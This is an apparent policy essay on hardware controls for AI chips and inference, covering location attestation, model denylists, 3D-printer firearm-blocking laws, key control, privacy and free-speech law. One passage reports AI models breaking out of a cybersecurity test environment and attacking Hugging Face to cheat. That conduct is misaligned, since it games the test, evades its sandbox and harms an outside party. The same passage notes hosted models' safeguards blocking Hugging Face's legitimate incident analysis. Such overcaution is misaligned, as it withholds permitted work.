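| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
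| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if suitable | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, was mainly responsible for the delays, but gives no evidence for this. The industry's opposition is documented, though its technical case may be weaker than its public position. In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that NVIDIA had privately told Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who sponsored the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable (Newsroom America summarises the article). NVIDIA had already built something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

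Supporters tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which relays a Politico report.

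House Republicans then published a new text of the defence bill. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), it would limit total shipments of the chips concerned to mainland China and Macau to half the volume supplied to customers for use in the United States. The Commerce Department would also have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The short report does not mention the Chip Security Act, so it does not show whether the negotiators kept the requirement for security mechanisms. Both chambers still had to vote on the text.

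### From a chip's location to its use

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and times how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so the distance between the server and the chip is limited:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key. Slow networks make the estimate less precise, so a verifier needs servers fairly near the approved site.

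The reply proves that a particular chip signed a particular number, but it contains no information about the weights in the chip's memory. A GPU in Singapore would pass the test whether it was running GLM-5.2, a version of GLM-5.2 without safeguards, or unrelated software such as a weather forecast. In the passages Rehman quotes, a failed check leads to a report to the Commerce Department, but nothing requires the chip to stop working.

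The Act could still make a later restriction easier to impose. The committee's version would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and owners would get used to chips that regularly contact a verifier. Under a later law, chips could renew expiring licences through the same contact, although the licences would still not distinguish one model from another.

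### 3D printers that must refuse firearm files

3D printers can make gun parts from designs that circulate freely online, and two American states have passed laws to make the printers screen published files before using them. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites federal figures in which the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported to the authorities rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures do not show how many of these guns were made with 3D printers.

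The comparison with AI chips is fairly close. A user downloads a 3D design, and a program called a slicer divides it into layers and converts them into movement instructions, which the printer carries out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out in *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) that these instructions contain no overall description of the object. The slicer is therefore like an inference engine, and the printer, like a GPU, receives low-level instructions from software that the user controls.

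New York acted first, in a budget bill that the governor signed on 27 May 2026. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale or delivery in the state of 3D printers that lack blocking technology. A working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (2026), the state will also build a library of firearm designs and share it with printer manufacturers and software companies, subject to safeguards against leaks. Lieb reports that the ban will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the working group finds that the technology is not yet feasible.

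California's law, which the governor signed on 26 September, depends even more on proof that blocking works. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. One year after that, selling a printer that does not meet them becomes illegal. Even if the department found a suitable standard at its first check in July 2027, the ban might not begin until July 2030. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

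Critics doubt that such a standard is possible. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, and that if a filter allowed hand drills, designers would make guns that looked like drills. Stevenson expects that ASTM will never issue a standard and calls the law "effectively neutered". Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hook could resemble a part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, said the association supports the legislation but "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

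Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes and would benefit from the laws, disagrees and calls the method mature and ready for this use. But Stevenson's "never" is too strong. The California text sets no maximum error rate, so ASTM could in principle publish a standard for a filter that catches common designs and misses disguised ones.

A gun part may also be easier to recognise than a language model. Someone can print the part in pieces, but it still has to have a working shape, whereas a model's weights can be reordered without changing its answers. If lawmakers were unwilling to require printers to block gun parts until somebody showed that this was feasible, a law on AI chips would presumably need a similar demonstration, which nobody has yet provided.

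The California bill also faced the problem of forks, because many 3D printers run open-source firmware that owners can replace. Earlier versions of the bill made it a crime to disable the blocking technology, which EFF objected would in effect outlaw independent firmware. *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* explains that a later version allowed open-source programs only if they included an approved check. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that lawmakers eventually dropped the crime of disabling the check. Making a gun illegally remains an offence, but the new law itself does not punish someone who buys an approved printer and installs different firmware.

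A law on inference engines would face the same choice. Punishing people who publish llama.cpp without the check would make the check harder to avoid, but it would also threaten programmers who removed it for reasons such as speed or false alarms. If the law exempted those programmers, anyone could use their versions to avoid the check.

Neither state requires owners to alter printers they already have. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, notes the exemption for existing machines. Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million of them worldwide. But California's law bans the sale of any printer without the technology once the rule takes effect, and it makes no express exception for second-hand printers.

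### Who would hold the approval key

If engineers solved the technical problems and every new accelerator accepted a signed list of forbidden models, whoever signed the list could decide which models other people's computers ran. A government could add a model because it answered questions about corruption or competed with a domestic product. A company that held the signing key could favour its own models. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can use such a power.

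FlexHEG's requirement for several signatures would protect against one hostile government, but not against a rule that all the governments wanted. A law could also restrict the list to models that failed a published test and let developers appeal to a court. These safeguards are worth having, although they depend on institutions that would come under pressure in an emergency.

An attacker who stole an approval key might also be able to block the models that hospitals or power companies used. In an August 2025 blog post, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the recovery feature because it relied on a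 16-bit checksum, short enough for a computer to guess by trial and error. The government later abandoned the chip.

The comparison is a stronger argument against a remote off-switch than against a location check, because a location check doesn't let the verifier stop the chip. NVIDIA's firmware-signing key is already powerful, but owners can decline an update, and a mandatory list would remove that choice.

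### Privacy and legitimate research

Many people run models locally so that nobody else can read their prompts. An engine could preserve that privacy by downloading a denylist and comparing hashes on the user's own machine without reporting the result. But an auditor who renewed a chip's licence based on its records would learn something about what the owner had been doing, and a location check discloses where the owner keeps the chip. Mir warns of a similar problem with 3D printers, where sending designs to a cloud service for screening could expose private or commercially valuable work.

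Even a check that normally reports nothing can cause alarm. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service, and would alert Apple only after a number of matches. Critics objected that governments could demand other entries on the list, and researchers soon produced harmless pictures that the system mistook for other pictures. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A model denylist would contain the names or hashes of published models, so outsiders could inspect it much more easily than a list of illegal photographs. That would make secret additions harder, but also tell users which models the authorities considered most dangerous.

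An incident in July 2026 gave defenders of open models a strong example. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without any sensitive data leaving its systems. A filter in the inference engine might have refused the same requests, and a chip that blocked GLM-5.2 would have ruled out this solution.

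A government could address this by exempting accredited security teams. That might suit Hugging Face or a bank, but it would be less useful to a small company that discovered an attack and had never applied for accreditation. Attackers would also try to obtain or steal accreditation. Safety researchers have a related difficulty because they fine-tune models and sometimes remove safeguards to test how well they hold. An allowlist would require approval for each experimental version. A denylist limited to a few models would interfere less, though those might well be the models researchers most needed to study.

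### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Running a model on its own servers gives a hospital in Brazil or a ministry in France some protection against decisions made in Washington. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, nobody could do the same to users of GLM-5.2. If American chips needed an American signature to run a model, that protection would largely disappear. A country could build data centres, train its staff and choose a French or Chinese model, and still need a foreign official's approval each time it changed the model.

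China has already used this concern against NVIDIA. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians called for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. It could no longer deny this so simply if the law required its chips to include a mechanism that could block models.

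Supporters of controls might offer other governments a vote on decisions, as FlexHEG's multiple signatures would allow. Those governments would then have a reason to accept the system, but most countries would probably not get a vote. The system would also need the cooperation of China, whose companies publish many of the best released models and make the main alternative chips. Talks between the United States and China have so far produced general statements about human control of AI, but nothing that would let either country decide which models the other's citizens can run.

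Buyers who disliked the restriction could switch to suppliers that did not apply it. The shift might take years, because Huawei cannot yet replace NVIDIA at scale and many companies would be reluctant to give up NVIDIA's software. In the meantime, a model denylist could endanger other controls. An overseas cloud company might tolerate a location check that never interferes with its customers' work. If the same chip could also block customers' models, the company would have a much stronger reason to buy another brand, and if it did, the United States would lose the location check too. Governments that care most about smuggling or large training runs may therefore prefer to leave released models out of any hardware agreement.

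### Code as speech

In the United States, a law that restricted the publication of weights or required changes to an inference engine would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In an earlier case about computer code, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in the 1990s because export rules required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was protected expression, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court reached a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

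This protection is not absolute. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. The program bypassed a restriction that stopped DVD players from playing unauthorised copies, so the case is a fairly close precedent for a ban on forks that remove a model check.

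Weights are harder to classify. Nobody writes them line by line, and people cannot read them as they read source code, which weakens the argument that they express ideas. But researchers publish weights to share results, and a law that restricted a model because of its answers would look more like censorship than one that restricted it because it could attack computers. It is also unclear whether weights count as "informational materials", whose exchange the president cannot restrict under the emergency powers behind most US sanctions.

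A separate objection is that requiring maintainers to add a check to their software would compel them to write code they disagree with. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to create software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, so the court never ruled on the argument.

A rule about the features of chips sold would be easier to defend, since governments routinely set technical requirements for products. Opponents could still challenge it if chips had to block particular models because of their output. Lawmakers thus have the least freedom to regulate the publication of code and weights and the most to regulate chips, where models are hardest to recognise.
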